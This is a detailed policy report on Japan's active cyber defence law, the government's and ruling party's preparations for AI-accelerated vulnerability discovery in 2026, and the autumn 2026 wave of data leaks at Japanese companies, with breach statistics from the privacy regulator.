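# How Japan's government and ruling party responded to the AI-assisted cyberattacks of autumn 2026

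## Who defends Japan's computer networks, and under which law

In autumn 2026, a wave of intrusions and personal-data leaks hit Japanese companies, and many of the attackers probably used artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet and the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which she leads, responded with alerts, party proposals and a package of emergency measures on 6 November. They also planned to amend a law whose main powers had taken effect only on 1 October.

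The Cyber Response Capability Strengthening Act (the 2025 Act) is the core of Japan's programme of active cyber defence. Active cyber defence means finding and stopping attacks before or while they do harm, by sharing information, analysing communications data and acting against attackers' servers. The Act was designed with power grids, banks and telephone networks in mind, and most Japanese companies have no duties under it.

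### The institutions

No single agency defends Japan's networks. Companies and ministries secure their own systems, and several public bodies coordinate, regulate, warn or investigate around them.

The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) coordinates the defence of Japan's computer networks. It is part of the Cabinet Secretariat, the prime minister's staff organisation, and replaced a smaller centre, NISC, in July 2025. Its listed duties include monitoring government ministries' information systems. The journalist Kojima (小島, 2026) points out in *高市首相、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を指示 民間企業への不審な通信も政府が監視・分析へ？* that they do not include monitoring suspicious traffic to private companies. The Cabinet Office, which is separate from the Cabinet Secretariat, administers the 2025 Act day to day under the NCO's coordination.

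The industry ministry oversees energy companies, credit-card companies and much of the IT industry. Its Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) handles reports of vulnerabilities (flaws in software or its settings that let an attacker in) and publishes warnings. The communications ministry regulates telecoms carriers and broadcasters. Its research institute, NICT, runs sensors that counted about 63 billion packets of attack traffic in 2015 and 686 billion in 2024.

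The police investigate computer crime, and the Defense Ministry protects the networks of the Self-Defense Forces (SDF). Since 1 October 2026 both have also been able to enter and disable servers used in attacks. Companies must report serious leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC), the privacy regulator. The Financial Services Agency supervises banks, brokers and insurers and receives their reports of outages and cyberattacks.

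The LDP's National Cybersecurity Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, is a party policy body and not part of the government. It can question officials and submit proposals to the prime minister, and its proposals are influential because the LDP leads the government. But it cannot spend public money or give orders to a ministry, and nothing it proposes takes effect until the cabinet adopts it or the Diet, Japan's parliament, passes it. It is easily confused with the government's Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and which includes all the cabinet ministers.

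### From the 2022 strategy to the 2025 Act

The programme began with the National Security Strategy of 16 December 2022. In it, the cabinet aimed to match or surpass the major Western countries in cyber defence, and undertook to introduce active cyber defence against serious attacks that fall short of armed attack. It planned to work out three measures: more information-sharing with private companies, the use of domestic carriers' data to detect attackers' servers, and powers to break into and disable those servers. The NCO reproduces the passage in its guide to the law, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (国家サイバー統括室, 2025).

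A panel of 17 lawyers, engineers, executives and academics then met from June to November 2024. Its report, *サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた提言* (サイバー安全保障分野での対応能力の向上に向けた有識者会議, 2024), settled most of the design, and three of its arguments explain the Act's form.

The panel wanted the law to require incident reports only from companies whose failure could endanger the country and its people. Other operators of important services would keep reporting through their ministries under an existing action plan. Holders of sensitive technology might join an information-sharing scheme if they agreed to report incidents.

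Japan's wiretapping law is for criminal investigations, in which a judge authorises the interception of specified communications connected with a suspected crime. Preventing an attack requires monitoring communications before there is a suspected crime, so the panel concluded that Japan needed an entirely new kind of scheme. Article 21 of the constitution protects the secrecy of communications, but the panel said that a law may restrict that secrecy for the public welfare where the restriction is necessary and reasonable, provided that the rules are detailed and an independent body enforces them.

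It rejected requiring a warrant to disable servers because the procedure would be too slow. Instead, it modeled the power on the law that lets police officers act on the spot against an immediate danger. The police would act first, and the SDF would join them where there was special need.

On 7 February 2025 the cabinet approved two bills: the Act and a bill amending existing statutes, including those governing the police and the SDF. The Diet spent 39 hours and 20 minutes on them. The lower house added an article on respect for the secrecy of communications, a list of figures that the oversight body must report to the Diet, and a clause requiring a later review. The upper house passed both bills on 16 May 2025, and they were promulgated on 23 May.

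Japan's active cyber defence law dates from May 2025, so some news reports are wrong to say that Japan "legalized" the practice in October 2026. On 17 March 2026, the cabinet chose 1 October as the start date for operations, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026). One large part of the Act was not yet in force on that date.

### Registration, incident reports and the council

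The duties that started on 1 October 2026 apply to core infrastructure operators. According to *サイバー対処能力強化法*, a guide for listed companies by the lawyer Watanabe (渡邉, 2026), a company must meet two conditions to be one. The responsible minister must have designated it under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022, and it must use at least one computer whose compromise could stop or degrade an essential system.

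Designation covers 15 sectors: electricity, gas, oil, water, railways, road freight, ocean shipping, port transport, airlines, airports, telecoms, broadcasting, post, finance and credit cards. On 1 July 2026 there were 258 designated companies. The thresholds are high, so a bank qualifies if it has ¥10 trillion in deposits, 10 million accounts or 10,000 cash machines, and a railway qualifies if it has 1,000 kilometres of passenger line. An amendment of June 2026 added health care, intended to cover large advanced hospitals, but it had not taken effect by mid-August.

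An operator must register the computers in question with its sector minister, giving the names of the product and its maker or, for a cloud system, the service and its provider. Besides the machine that runs the turbine or the bank ledger, the duty can cover the firewall, the VPN gateway (the device through which staff connect from outside), the system that checks passwords, and equipment on the same stretch of network. A rented cloud service can also qualify, because the duty depends on how a system is used rather than who owns it. Operators must register new equipment within four months, and equipment already in place on 1 October 2026 by 31 March 2027. When somebody finds a flaw in a product, the government can use the register to see which operators run it and warn them. It can do this only in part until the register is more complete.

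Operators must report incidents to their sector minister and the prime minister, with the NCO handling the reports to the prime minister. The first report is due "promptly" after the operator recognises the incident, and a full report is due within 30 days. Draft guidance from July 2026 interpreted "promptly" as three to five days for ransomware and most other intrusions, and as soon as possible for attacks that flood a system with traffic. The time is counted from when the operator can reasonably judge that the event is reportable, rather than from when an alarm goes off.

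Watanabe illustrates the difficulty with a cloud provider that notices odd traffic on Monday and tells its client, a core infrastructure operator, on Thursday. The client has the duty to report, but it has already lost three days. That is a long delay when attackers automate their work, and the first report adds another three to five days.

The penalties are mild. An operator that fails to register or report commits an offence only if it then disobeys the minister's order to correct the failure, and the fine is at most ¥2 million. Refusing to hand over documents, or falsifying them, can bring a fine of up to ¥300,000.

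Separate provisions cover suppliers of hardware, software and cloud services, including foreign suppliers. If a vulnerability in a product affects the types of system that core infrastructure operators register, the minister responsible for the supplier can ask it to remedy the problem, and the supplier must try to answer questions.

The Act also creates a public-private council to pass information back to companies. Members join by consent, accept a duty of confidentiality and may have to supply material when asked. In return they get threat information that the government would not publish, exercises, and help in the first stage of an incident. The summary of the government's draft policy for running the Act, *サイバー対処能力強化法に基づく基本方針案の概要* (内閣府, 2025), adds that the council should explain attackers' aims to executives as well as give technical indicators to specialists. Kojima cites reports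 that about 100 organisations joined, most of them core infrastructure operators. Companies outside the council receive a version of the information with the secrets removed.

### Communications information

The most contested part of the Act concerns communications information, meaning data about internet traffic. Attackers rarely strike from their own machines and instead work through chains of hijacked routers and computers, mostly abroad. The police traced 99.4% of the attack-related traffic they observed in 2024 to foreign internet addresses. The victim can see only the last machine in the chain. Traffic data can reveal more of the chain, and Japan is well placed to collect it because most trans-Pacific cable traffic changes cables there.

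The Act's powers of compulsory collection cover traffic that passes through Japan between two foreign countries, enters Japan from abroad, or leaves Japan for another country. They do not cover traffic that begins and ends in Japan, although the Jiji report of March 2026 lists communications within Japan among those the government will monitor.

One way to obtain the data is by agreement. The prime minister, acting through the Cabinet Office, can contract with a core infrastructure operator to receive copies of its traffic, analyse the part that came in from abroad and give the operator the results. Either side can ask for talks, and the other must take part unless it has good reason not to, but neither has to sign an agreement. Under article 12, any other business that uses telecoms services can make a similar agreement, but neither side has a duty to hold talks. Article 12 has had little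 attention, though it is the only provision in the Act that offers ordinary companies analysis of their own traffic.

The other way to collect traffic needs no consent from those communicating. *我が国における能動的サイバー防御法制の動向* (KDDI Research, KDDI総合研究所, 2026), a briefing from a carrier's think tank, sets out the conditions. For traffic passing through Japan between foreign countries, the government must show that it cannot otherwise understand a serious attack and that a particular carrier facility probably carries the related traffic. It may then copy traffic amounting to up to 30% of that facility's transmission capacity for up to six months. The test is narrower for traffic into or out of Japan. There must be a particular foreign machine under suspicion or a particular technical trace, such as a known attack command, and the limit is three months. The oversight body must approve each measure and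 each extension. The carrier may not refuse to help without good reason.

A machine then filters the collected traffic before any person sees it. The filter keeps only technical data relevant to the attack under investigation, such as internet addresses, times, protocols and commands sent to computers, and the government must immediately delete the rest. The government may not keep subject lines, message texts, attachments, phone conversations or the contents of web pages. For transit traffic and traffic obtained by agreement, the filter must search on at least two relevant items. Email addresses count as technical data, but officials must mask them so that they do not identify anyone, and may unmask them only where the analysis specially requires it.

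The retention period is up to two years from the start of the next fiscal year and can be extended by up to two years at a time. The Act forbids using the material for criminal investigation. An official who leaks a database of the material faces up to four years in prison.

The independent body is the Cyber Communications Information Oversight Commission. It has a chair and four members, whom the prime minister appoints with the consent of both houses of the Diet. It approves the collection of data without consent, inspects how agencies handle the data, and can issue recommendations and demand disciplinary action. Its annual report to the Diet must give the number of requests and approvals.

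Whether all this satisfies the constitution is still disputed. TV Asahi (テレ朝NEWS), in *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026), reported continuing concern about the secrecy of communications on the day operations began. The written rules are fairly strict, but it is not yet possible to judge how closely five commissioners can examine technical requests, because collection has not started.

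### Access and neutralisation

The power to enter and disable a server used in an attack drew the most attention on 1 October. Japan's law against unauthorised computer access would otherwise prohibit this, even for defence. In *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*, the engineer Jxck (2026) cites the 2024 US operation against Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, as the kind of case that persuaded Japan. US officials remotely accessed old routers and deleted the group's malware. The routers belonged to ordinary people who were unaware of the problem.

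The decision involves several bodies. The National Security Council, where the prime minister meets the senior security ministers, set the procedure in a December 2025 guideline, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針* (国家安全保障会議, 2025). The guideline's typical case is a campaign in which one group repeatedly attacks the same kind of target with the same methods and servers.

1. The National Security Secretariat, the council's staff, drafts a response policy with the NCO, the police, the foreign ministry and the Defense Ministry.
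2. The council deliberates on the policy. It must do so whenever a target server is abroad, which will be nearly always, and for servers in Japan when national security is at stake.
3. The NCO, under the minister for cybersecurity, decides for each operation whether the police, the SDF or both will act.
4. The officers concerned seek the oversight commission's approval. If the server may be abroad they must also consult the foreign minister, who considers whether international law allows the step.
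5. Under the command of the police or the defense minister, they log in, often through the same hole that the attacker used, look for the attack programs, and stop or delete them or lock the attacker out.

If there is no time to wait for the commission, officers may act first and notify it promptly afterwards. Only officers the head of the National Police Agency has named may do this work, and only when an attack threatens serious harm to life, body or property and leaves no time for delay. They can also order the server's administrator to act.

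The SDF can act only under stricter conditions. The prime minister must order the deployment, after deliberation in the council and a cabinet decision. The attack must come from abroad, be highly organised, and strike important computers of the state, local government, core infrastructure or certain defence companies. The SDF's special skills or information must be indispensable, and the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, must request or agree to its involvement. A separate provision lets SDF personnel protect their own computers and those of US forces in Japan.

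A senior government figure, quoted anonymously by TV Asahi, compared the new power to the capability to strike enemy bases. The comparison seems too grand for remotely deleting malware, much of it on machines whose owners are themselves victims. The timing is also a weakness. The 2024 panel held that neutralisation would need far more detailed observation of attacks than Japan had, and looked to communications information to supply it. But the power to disable servers began in October 2026, and the power to collect that information may follow more than a year later. Until then, the police and the SDF must find their targets from incident reports, their own intelligence and information from allies. In *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future expected the main constraint to be how quickly Japan could connect such clues, and this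 looks right.

### What is in force, and since when

The Act and its companion law take effect in stages.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | General provisions of the Act; the reorganised government headquarters and related posts |
| By 22 May 2026 | Oversight commission (in existence by August 2026) |
| 1 October 2026 | Equipment registration, incident reports, public-private council, access and neutralisation |
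| 31 March 2027 | Deadline for registering equipment already in use on 1 October 2026 |
| By 23 November 2027 | Use of communications information, by agreement or without consent |
| About three years after that | Government review of reporting and of the use of communications information |

Recorded Future gives 23 November 2027 as the day the powers begin, but the Act sets only a latest date, two and a half years after promulgation. The cabinet may choose an earlier one, and TV Asahi reported that the government was aiming for autumn 2027. The commission had to exist sooner because neutralisation needs its approval. In mid-August, Trend Micro's *「能動的サイバー防御」で組織は何に備えるべきか* (2026) counted the commission among the parts already in place.

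### A power company and a car-rental firm

Suppose that in December 2026 an intruder uses a flaw in one model of VPN gateway to break into the networks of a regional electricity grid operator and a car rental company. The rental company keeps scans of its customers' driving licences.

The grid company is a core infrastructure operator, because every company that runs a transmission network is designated as one. If the gateway leads towards the control systems, the company has until 31 March 2027 to register it. It must report the intrusion promptly to the industry minister and the prime minister, and submit a full report within 30 days, even if the power supply was unaffected. In some cases it must also report a failed attempt. The NCO can then compare the report with others and warn other operators that use the same gateway, and the industry ministry can contact the maker.

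If the intruder also copied customers' bills, the company may have to file a separate report with the PPC, because the law treats a leak of personal data separately from a threat to service. If the intruder had reached only a marketing database with no connection to the grid, the PPC report might be the only one required.

The car-rental firm is in none of the 15 sectors. The nearest is road freight, which covers hauliers with at least 5,000 vehicles and nationwide reach. The firm therefore does not have to register equipment or report incidents under the Act, however many licence scans it has lost. It must report a serious leak to the PPC, which is concerned with the people whose licences were scanned. If its shares are listed, it may also have to inform the market. It can go to the police, as any victim of crime can. But the Act does not require the firm to tell the NCO about the flaw in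 the gateway, although the same flaw threatens the grid. The Act judges importance by whether an essential service might stop, so holding a large store of identity documents does not count.

The Act offers the rental firm some help. The firm can read the public warnings, and once the communications provisions take effect it can seek an agreement under article 12. Police neutralisation is not limited to attacks on infrastructure, since serious harm to property can be enough. The 2024 panel advised concentrating scarce skills on the state and vital services but did not rule out other cases. The SDF cannot defend the firm through its main legal route, because the firm's computers are not on the list of those it may be ordered to protect.

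Neither company may ever break into the attacker's server itself. Jxck explains that a victim cannot order a neutralisation under the system either. Even so, GMO Internet, a hosting company whose customers suffered in October, publicly asked the government for one.

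## Preparations for AI-driven attacks, May to September 2026

Japan's government had almost six months' notice that AI would make cyberattacks faster. On 7 April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic gave access only to a limited group, including large technology companies and operators of critical infrastructure, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

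Such a model helps whoever has it, attacker or defender. When a software maker learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, which each customer then has to install, often after testing it and sometimes by stopping a service. Until a customer installs the patch, an attacker who knows of the flaw can still get in. If AI finds many flaws, customers have more patches to install at once, and if attackers also use AI, customers have less time to install each one. Most of the government's work that spring dealt with this problem, mainly by asking organisations to patch faster.

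### From the banks to the cabinet

Financial regulators acted first. On 24 April the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the heads of the three largest banks, executives of the Tokyo Stock Exchange and an official from the NCO. She told them the threat was "already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

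Takaichi extended the work to other sectors on 12 May. At an informal meeting of ministers, she ordered that cybersecurity measures be taken as soon as possible (Jiji Press, *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*, 2026). Two days later Taira brought her the LDP's proposals, and she told him that finding vulnerabilities was "a race against time" (Jiji Press, *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*, 2026). On 18 May ministries and agencies held their first joint meeting on the subject and adopted Project YATA-Shield, a package of measures.

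### The LDP's proposals of 14 May

The LDP cybersecurity headquarters had been preparing a broader document, which covers Mythos only in its annex. *国家安全保障戦略等改定や日本成長戦略策定に向けた提言* (自由民主党国家サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部, 2026) begins with state-backed hackers, who were breaking into infrastructure and working with criminal gangs. The party wrote that some of these intrusions were thought to be reconnaissance for wartime sabotage. It also cited the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, whose aims reportedly included damaging the British economy. The party concluded that the distinction between peacetime and wartime no longer meant anything in cyberspace, and that society as a whole had to become more resilient.

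The party observed that attackers could already use AI to automate most steps of an attack. It also cited forecasts that openly downloadable models as capable as Mythos were only months away. If those forecasts were right, Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos would give Japan a few months at most to prepare.

Its requests on defence were mainly about the state:

- The Cabinet Secretariat and Cabinet Office, the police, and the Defense Ministry with the SDF should build up the staff and organisation to carry out the 2025 Act together.
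- The NCO should direct campaigns against attackers, choosing among taking down their infrastructure, naming them publicly, and access and neutralisation. The aim was to impose costs on attackers continuously.
- The government should study how to gather intelligence in cyberspace for national security.
- It should adopt a cloud service under Japanese control for its most sensitive data, and settle how to buy and run it by the end of 2026.
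- It should protect regional offices and embassies as well as ministry headquarters, and improve its response to foreign disinformation.

The party wanted ministries to revise orders and guidelines whenever necessary. It planned to review the Act itself only around 2030, about three years after the Act was due to take full effect in autumn 2027, but that timetable lasted less than six months.

The party's requests on resilience were more relevant to the companies attacked in the autumn. The party asked for stronger protection of important sectors outside core infrastructure. It wanted local governments, small firms, hospitals and universities, which struggle to defend themselves alone, to share staff, know-how and systems. It also wanted companies to replace software that its makers no longer support and to plan how they would keep supplying customers after an attack.

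The LDP had promised in its election manifesto to revise Japan's three national security documents (the National Security Strategy and the two defence plans that accompany it) during 2026. The headquarters marked the requests in its chapters on the Act, government systems, intelligence and disinformation for that revision. It marked those in the resilience chapter for the government's economic growth strategy, reasoning that attacks on companies would undermine investment. The party thus left the protection of most companies to economic policy, although it had just written that security and ordinary economic life were no longer separable.

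The annex on Mythos was more urgent in tone. In it, the party called for starting with finance, because financial systems are tightly interconnected, work in real time and attract attackers. The Financial Services Agency had already set up a public-private framework, nicknamed the Japanese Project Glasswing, and the party wanted to add IT companies and online finance firms and then copy the arrangement in other sectors. The party also wanted the state to get access to Mythos and later models, including preview versions. In an interview, *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), Taira explained the need to work with American companies.

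### Project YATA-Shield

The government's package, Project YATA-Shield, came four days after the party's proposals. Jiji Press described it in *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure* (2026). YATA stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI" and alludes to the Yata mirror, one of Japan's imperial treasures, which is supposed to reflect things accurately. The health ministry's summary, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, lists nine measures.

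Five of the nine items concern finding and fixing flaws: cooperation with foreign governments and large technology companies, warnings to software makers, technical help from Japan's AI Safety Institute, research and development, and the use of advanced AI in cyber defence. The other four are warnings to infrastructure operators, the finance-first approach and its extension to other sectors, training, and work on the government's own systems. The first five match the list in the LDP's annex, in the same order. The party and the ministries probably worked from a common draft, so it is hard to tell which of them led.

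The package asked different things of three groups:

| Group | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Government bodies | Leadership from the top; basic protections, with audits by each body and the NCO; a redesign of how they manage and install patches |
| Infrastructure operators | Executives to treat security as a necessary investment; basic protections, with checks on progress; quick assessment and repair of flaws |
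| Software makers | Use of advanced AI to find flaws before release; after release, early patches and quick delivery to customers |

Officials set out their expectations most fully in a warning to infrastructure operators, *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (国家サイバー統括室, 2026), which nine government bodies issued on 18 May. They predicted that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack would become extremely short, and that operators would have to deal with many flaws at once. They therefore advised operators to review known flaws they had left unpatched and rank them by severity, likelihood of attack and effect on the business. Because installing a patch can interrupt a service, they also advised operators to decide in advance how to choose between patching a flaw and keeping the service running.

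Much of the remaining advice was older, such as keeping an inventory of equipment, controlling access, making backups and rehearsing recovery. The warning cited an evaluation of Mythos by Britain's AI Security Institute that had again found these basics important. Following American guidance, it said operators should be able to cut their outside connections, keep essential services running in isolation, and rebuild damaged systems before reconnecting. It recommended using AI for detection and response, while taking care not to leak confidential data into the tools. Operators should report any incident, or signs of one, to the NCO through their ministry.

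This was sensible advice, and it covered more organisations than the 2025 Act does, including local governments and defence manufacturers. But the government worded it as a request. Ministries would check on progress, but operators that did little would face no penalty, and the official summary of the package gives no budget or deadlines. The government also did not address the warning to retailers, rental firms or other companies outside the chosen sectors.

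### Progress by July

Some preparations moved quickly. At a briefing on 28 May, the transport ministry passed the requests to the operators it supervises. Asia News Network reported in *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) that the government and some financial institutions had access to Mythos by early June. This met one of the LDP's requests within about three weeks.

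Companies had prepared less. In mid-July, Daiwa Institute of Research (2026) reported from conversations with companies that they had set up company-wide projects under senior executives, begun listing all their systems, and looked for old open-source patches they had missed. But they were essentially waiting for the flood of new patches that Mythos was expected to produce, without knowing how many there would be or what they would cover. Very few had started using the AI security tools already on sale. These are impressions, not survey results, but they suggest that companies had understood the warning and were mostly preparing to react.

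Ministers received a progress report on YATA-Shield on 31 July. Takaichi mentioned it in her published remarks but gave no results, so it remained unclear whether the project had reduced the number of unpatched systems.

### The meeting of 31 July

Takaichi chaired the sixth meeting of the government's Cybersecurity Strategic Headquarters and warned that cyberattacks "do not wait for our preparations", as translated in Jiji Press' *Japan Adopts Cybersecurity Policy for Early Threat Detection* (2026). *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*, by the lawyers Shimizu and Ishikawa (清水・石川, 2026), analyses the documents adopted at the meeting.

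The common standards for critical infrastructure were the most substantial preparation. Until then, protection had varied by sector, the government had not named the operators it meant to protect, and some core infrastructure operators fell outside the arrangements. The standards cover 16 sectors, including health care, chemicals and government services, which were not among the 15 in the 2025 Act. They apply directly to ministries. Each ministry must name its operators in a plan, renewed about once a year, and ministries and industry bodies must write certain protections into their sector's safety rules. These include executive oversight, control of suppliers, monitoring, backups, recovery, and measures against attacks that AI has made faster or larger. The standards are designed to keep damage tolerable, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

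The standards would be slow to change what operators do. The government expected them to apply from October, but sector rules would have to follow, and operators would then have to change their own systems.

A second document set out a policy on threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that ordinary defences have missed. Officials had found cases of malware reaching the control systems at the deepest level of a network and staying hidden for long periods. The government promised to provide training, practice and analysis of attackers' methods. The policy covers public bodies and infrastructure operators, and can also cover private companies whose loss of important information would seriously harm Japan. A large leak of customers' data might conceivably qualify, though the policy seems intended to protect national secrets and vital technology.

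*Cybersecurity 2026*, the annual report and plan, made YATA-Shield one of two priorities for the year. The other, cybersecurity as part of the growth strategy, did cover ordinary companies. The plan included a scheme for rating the security of firms in supply chains, certification for internet-connected products, shared help for small firms and hospitals, and a timetable for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The headquarters also adopted spending priorities, according to MLex's *Japan adopts threat-hunting policy, cybersecurity priorities* (2026).

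Takaichi then gave ministers three instructions, which the prime minister's office published in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部* (首相官邸, 2026). She told them to strengthen the response to AI, especially the security of government systems and how infrastructure operators handle flaws. She also told them to speed up preparations for 1 October, when the public-private council and the power of access and neutralisation would start. The third instruction was to raise the resilience of society as a whole, which she called a precondition for benefiting from investment in the growth strategy's 17 sectors.

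Food manufacturing is not among the Act's 15 sectors or the 16 in the new standards, although an attack had recently disrupted the frozen-food maker Nichirei and, through it, restaurant chains.

### A new minister two weeks before the start

Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister for cybersecurity and digital transformation, was to lead the work on the first instruction and share responsibility for the second, but he left the post before the new powers began. Takaichi reshuffled her cabinet on 17 September, the date of ABC News' *Takaichi shuffles Japan's Cabinet to revive sagging support, keeps key ministers* (2026), and Toshiharu Furukawa almost certainly succeeded Matsumoto that day. The Cabinet Office's *List of Ministers, State Ministers and Parliamentary Vice-Ministers* shows him in the post in late November.

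A week before the reshuffle, Jiji Press reported in *Takaichi Eyes Cabinet Portfolio Changes in Reshuffle* (2026) that Takaichi wanted one minister for both digital transformation and AI strategy, to reduce overlap. Furukawa has both portfolios and cybersecurity, a reasonable combination when the main worry is attacks that use AI. He also has science, space, oceans and intellectual property. Yasuhiro Hanashi has replaced Jiro Akama as chair of the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police. Thus at least two of the three ministers whom Takaichi had named in July to prepare the new powers had left those posts by late November.

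### The position on 30 September

The government could bring the Act's new powers into effect on time. The oversight commission already existed, and Trend Micro noted in August that a common form for reporting incidents was in use before reporting became a legal duty. The foreign ministry must advise on operations against servers abroad. On 1 September it opened a cybersecurity division, mainly to work on international rules and with allies (*Establishment of Cyber Security Policy Division, Foreign Policy Bureau*, 2026).

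On 17 August, about six weeks before companies had to comply, the government was still taking public comments on its guidance, draft report forms and list of exempt equipment, according to Watanabe. The NCO would also have to begin with an incomplete equipment register and without communications information.

The measures of the spring and summer had reached different stages:

| Measure | State on 30 September 2026 |
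|---|---|
| Warnings under YATA-Shield | Issued on 18 May |
| Access to Mythos for the government and some financial institutions | Obtained by early June |
| Public-private framework for AI threats in finance | In operation; extension to other sectors ordered |
| Common standards for critical infrastructure | Adopted; expected to apply from October |
| Threat-hunting support | Adopted as policy |
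| Security ratings for supply-chain companies | Planned |
| Government cloud for highly sensitive data | Proposed by the LDP, with decisions sought by the end of 2026 |
| Revision of the three security documents | Promised by the LDP for 2026 |

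## The attacks on Japanese companies and the part AI played in them

Attacks on Japanese companies had been increasing since July 2026, and reports of them multiplied in the first half of October, as the new powers took effect. Many of the attackers stole customer data through ordinary websites and phone apps, while others locked up systems or demanded money. Investigators found direct evidence that some attackers used AI, but established much less about who the attackers were.

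### The main cases

Times Car, a car-rental company, disclosed an intrusion on 29 September. Martins (2026) reported in *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* that the company lost a large number of scans of customers' driving licences. *2026年 情報漏洩・不正アクセスTier表* (セカヤサAIブログ, 2026), a post on a private blog that compiles companies' notices, puts the leak at about 6.6 million member accounts, which is not the same as the number of scans. Licence scans are more useful to criminals than most leaked data because a criminal can use one to help take out a loan in the customer's name.

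The railway company JR East lost 1.67 million email addresses, according to Martins. The company is large enough to be a core infrastructure operator, but the 2025 Act may not have required it to report the leak, because its train service does not depend on those addresses.

On 7 October ransomware, which encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them, hit part of IDC Frontier's cloud service. Inoue (井上, 2026) reported in *「異常な事態」、AI悪用は「否定する方が難しい状況」* that the attack affected about 500 organisations, including local governments. セカヤサAIブログ gives the number as 495. It adds that intruders looked up data on 48 companies through the provider's customer portal, but that by mid-October there was no confirmed sign they had taken it. Martins connects the attack with data leaks at hundreds of businesses, but the figure of about 500 refers to organisations whose services the attack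 disrupted.

A hacker demanded that GMO Internet Group, whose businesses include web hosting, currency trading and cybersecurity, pay $50 million by 21 October, according to a statement by its chief executive, Masatoshi Kumagai, reported by AFP (Japan Today's *Takaichi vows swift response to wave of cyberattacks*). A few days later, hackers claimed to have published sensitive customer data from the group. In an earlier, separate intrusion on 2 October, attackers took data on 894,082 members of infoQ, a survey site run by another GMO company, and made 611 fraudulent exchanges, presumably of the points that members earn.

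On 28 October the government disclosed that attackers had breached an official website for electricity and gas trading information, as Anderson, O'Neill and Gale (2026) reported in *Japan's Cyberattack Surge Tests Its Push to Strengthen Defenses*. The website carries market information and does not control the supply of power or gas, but the breach concerned the government as well as businesses.

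On the same day, Sony Life Insurance, the discount retailer Don Quijote, the games publisher Bandai Namco Entertainment, and Kyushu University and its hospital announced possible leaks. Two days later, the owner of the Muji brand, the restaurant operator Matsuya Foods, and All Nippon Airways did the same (Xinhua, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*, 2026).

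Some less famous cases were larger. セカヤサAIブログ lists these, several of them with provisional figures:

| Service | Date | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Shopserve, a platform for online shops | Intrusion from 21 May to 1 August | About 23.4 million people |
| Gyazo, an image-sharing service | Intrusion on 11 September | About 23.6 million user records |
| PeakManager, a system for salons | Disclosed on 24 September | About 22.2 million customer records |
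| Yakiniku King, a restaurant chain | Disclosed on 5 October | About 10.8 million members |

Shopserve and PeakManager hold data for many small businesses. An attacker who breaks into such a service gains access to customer data from every business that uses it, and the shops and salons can do little to prevent it.

### What the counts measure

The PPC normally keeps companies' reports to itself. In late October it published preliminary statistics for the first time, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The figures below come from the regulator's own table, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026):

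| Month in which the PPC received the report | Reports of unauthorised access | Of these, more than 1 million people affected | Of these, number affected unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 0 | 11 |
| June | 185 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 | 197 |

The PPC received about 10 reports a day in September and about 52 a day in the first 16 days of October. It had received 2,094 reports since April, already well above the 1,256 for the whole previous fiscal year. Most of the October reports concerned leaks affecting 100,000 people or fewer. In nearly a quarter of them, the company did not yet know how many people it would have to warn.

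These figures count reports, and the number of attacks could be quite different. Companies must report possible leaks as well as actual ones, and if a company had given the data to a contractor, both may report the same event. But the PPC's table leaves out public bodies, as well as banks, telecoms carriers and other businesses that report through their own ministries. The monthly figures also depend on when the reports arrived, and some of the intrusions will have happened earlier.

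Part of the October jump may come from companies that checked their logs after reading the news or the official alerts of 7 to 9 October. Those checks would not easily explain the rise in very large leaks. In 16 days, the PPC received 22 reports of leaks that each affected more than a million people, compared with 19 in the previous six months.

The same table is the source of the most quoted number of the autumn, about 260 million people affected since April. Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara announced it on 30 October (*Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April* (2026)). Japan has fewer than half that many inhabitants, and the PPC counted people once for each leak that included them. By 17 October, the blog had counted about 63 million people and 86 million accounts in publicly disclosed cases. Undisclosed leaks, cases that the blog missed and double reporting could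 all account for the difference.

Yutaka Sejiyama of the security company Macnica has a much narrower count. *相次ぐWEBシステムからの情報漏洩事案について* (瀬治山, 2026) reports 62 incidents in 2024, 84 in 2025 and 119 in 2026 up to 6 October, with 81 of the 119 disclosed since July. (Martins gives 86 for 2025, but only 84 fits Macnica's total of 265.) Sejiyama includes an incident only if an organisation in Japan has publicly disclosed the theft or leak of personal data through one of its web systems. A contractor's breach that affects many clients counts once. The count excludes ransomware and attacks that seem to be the work of unrelated groups, such as attacks using passwords stolen elsewhere.

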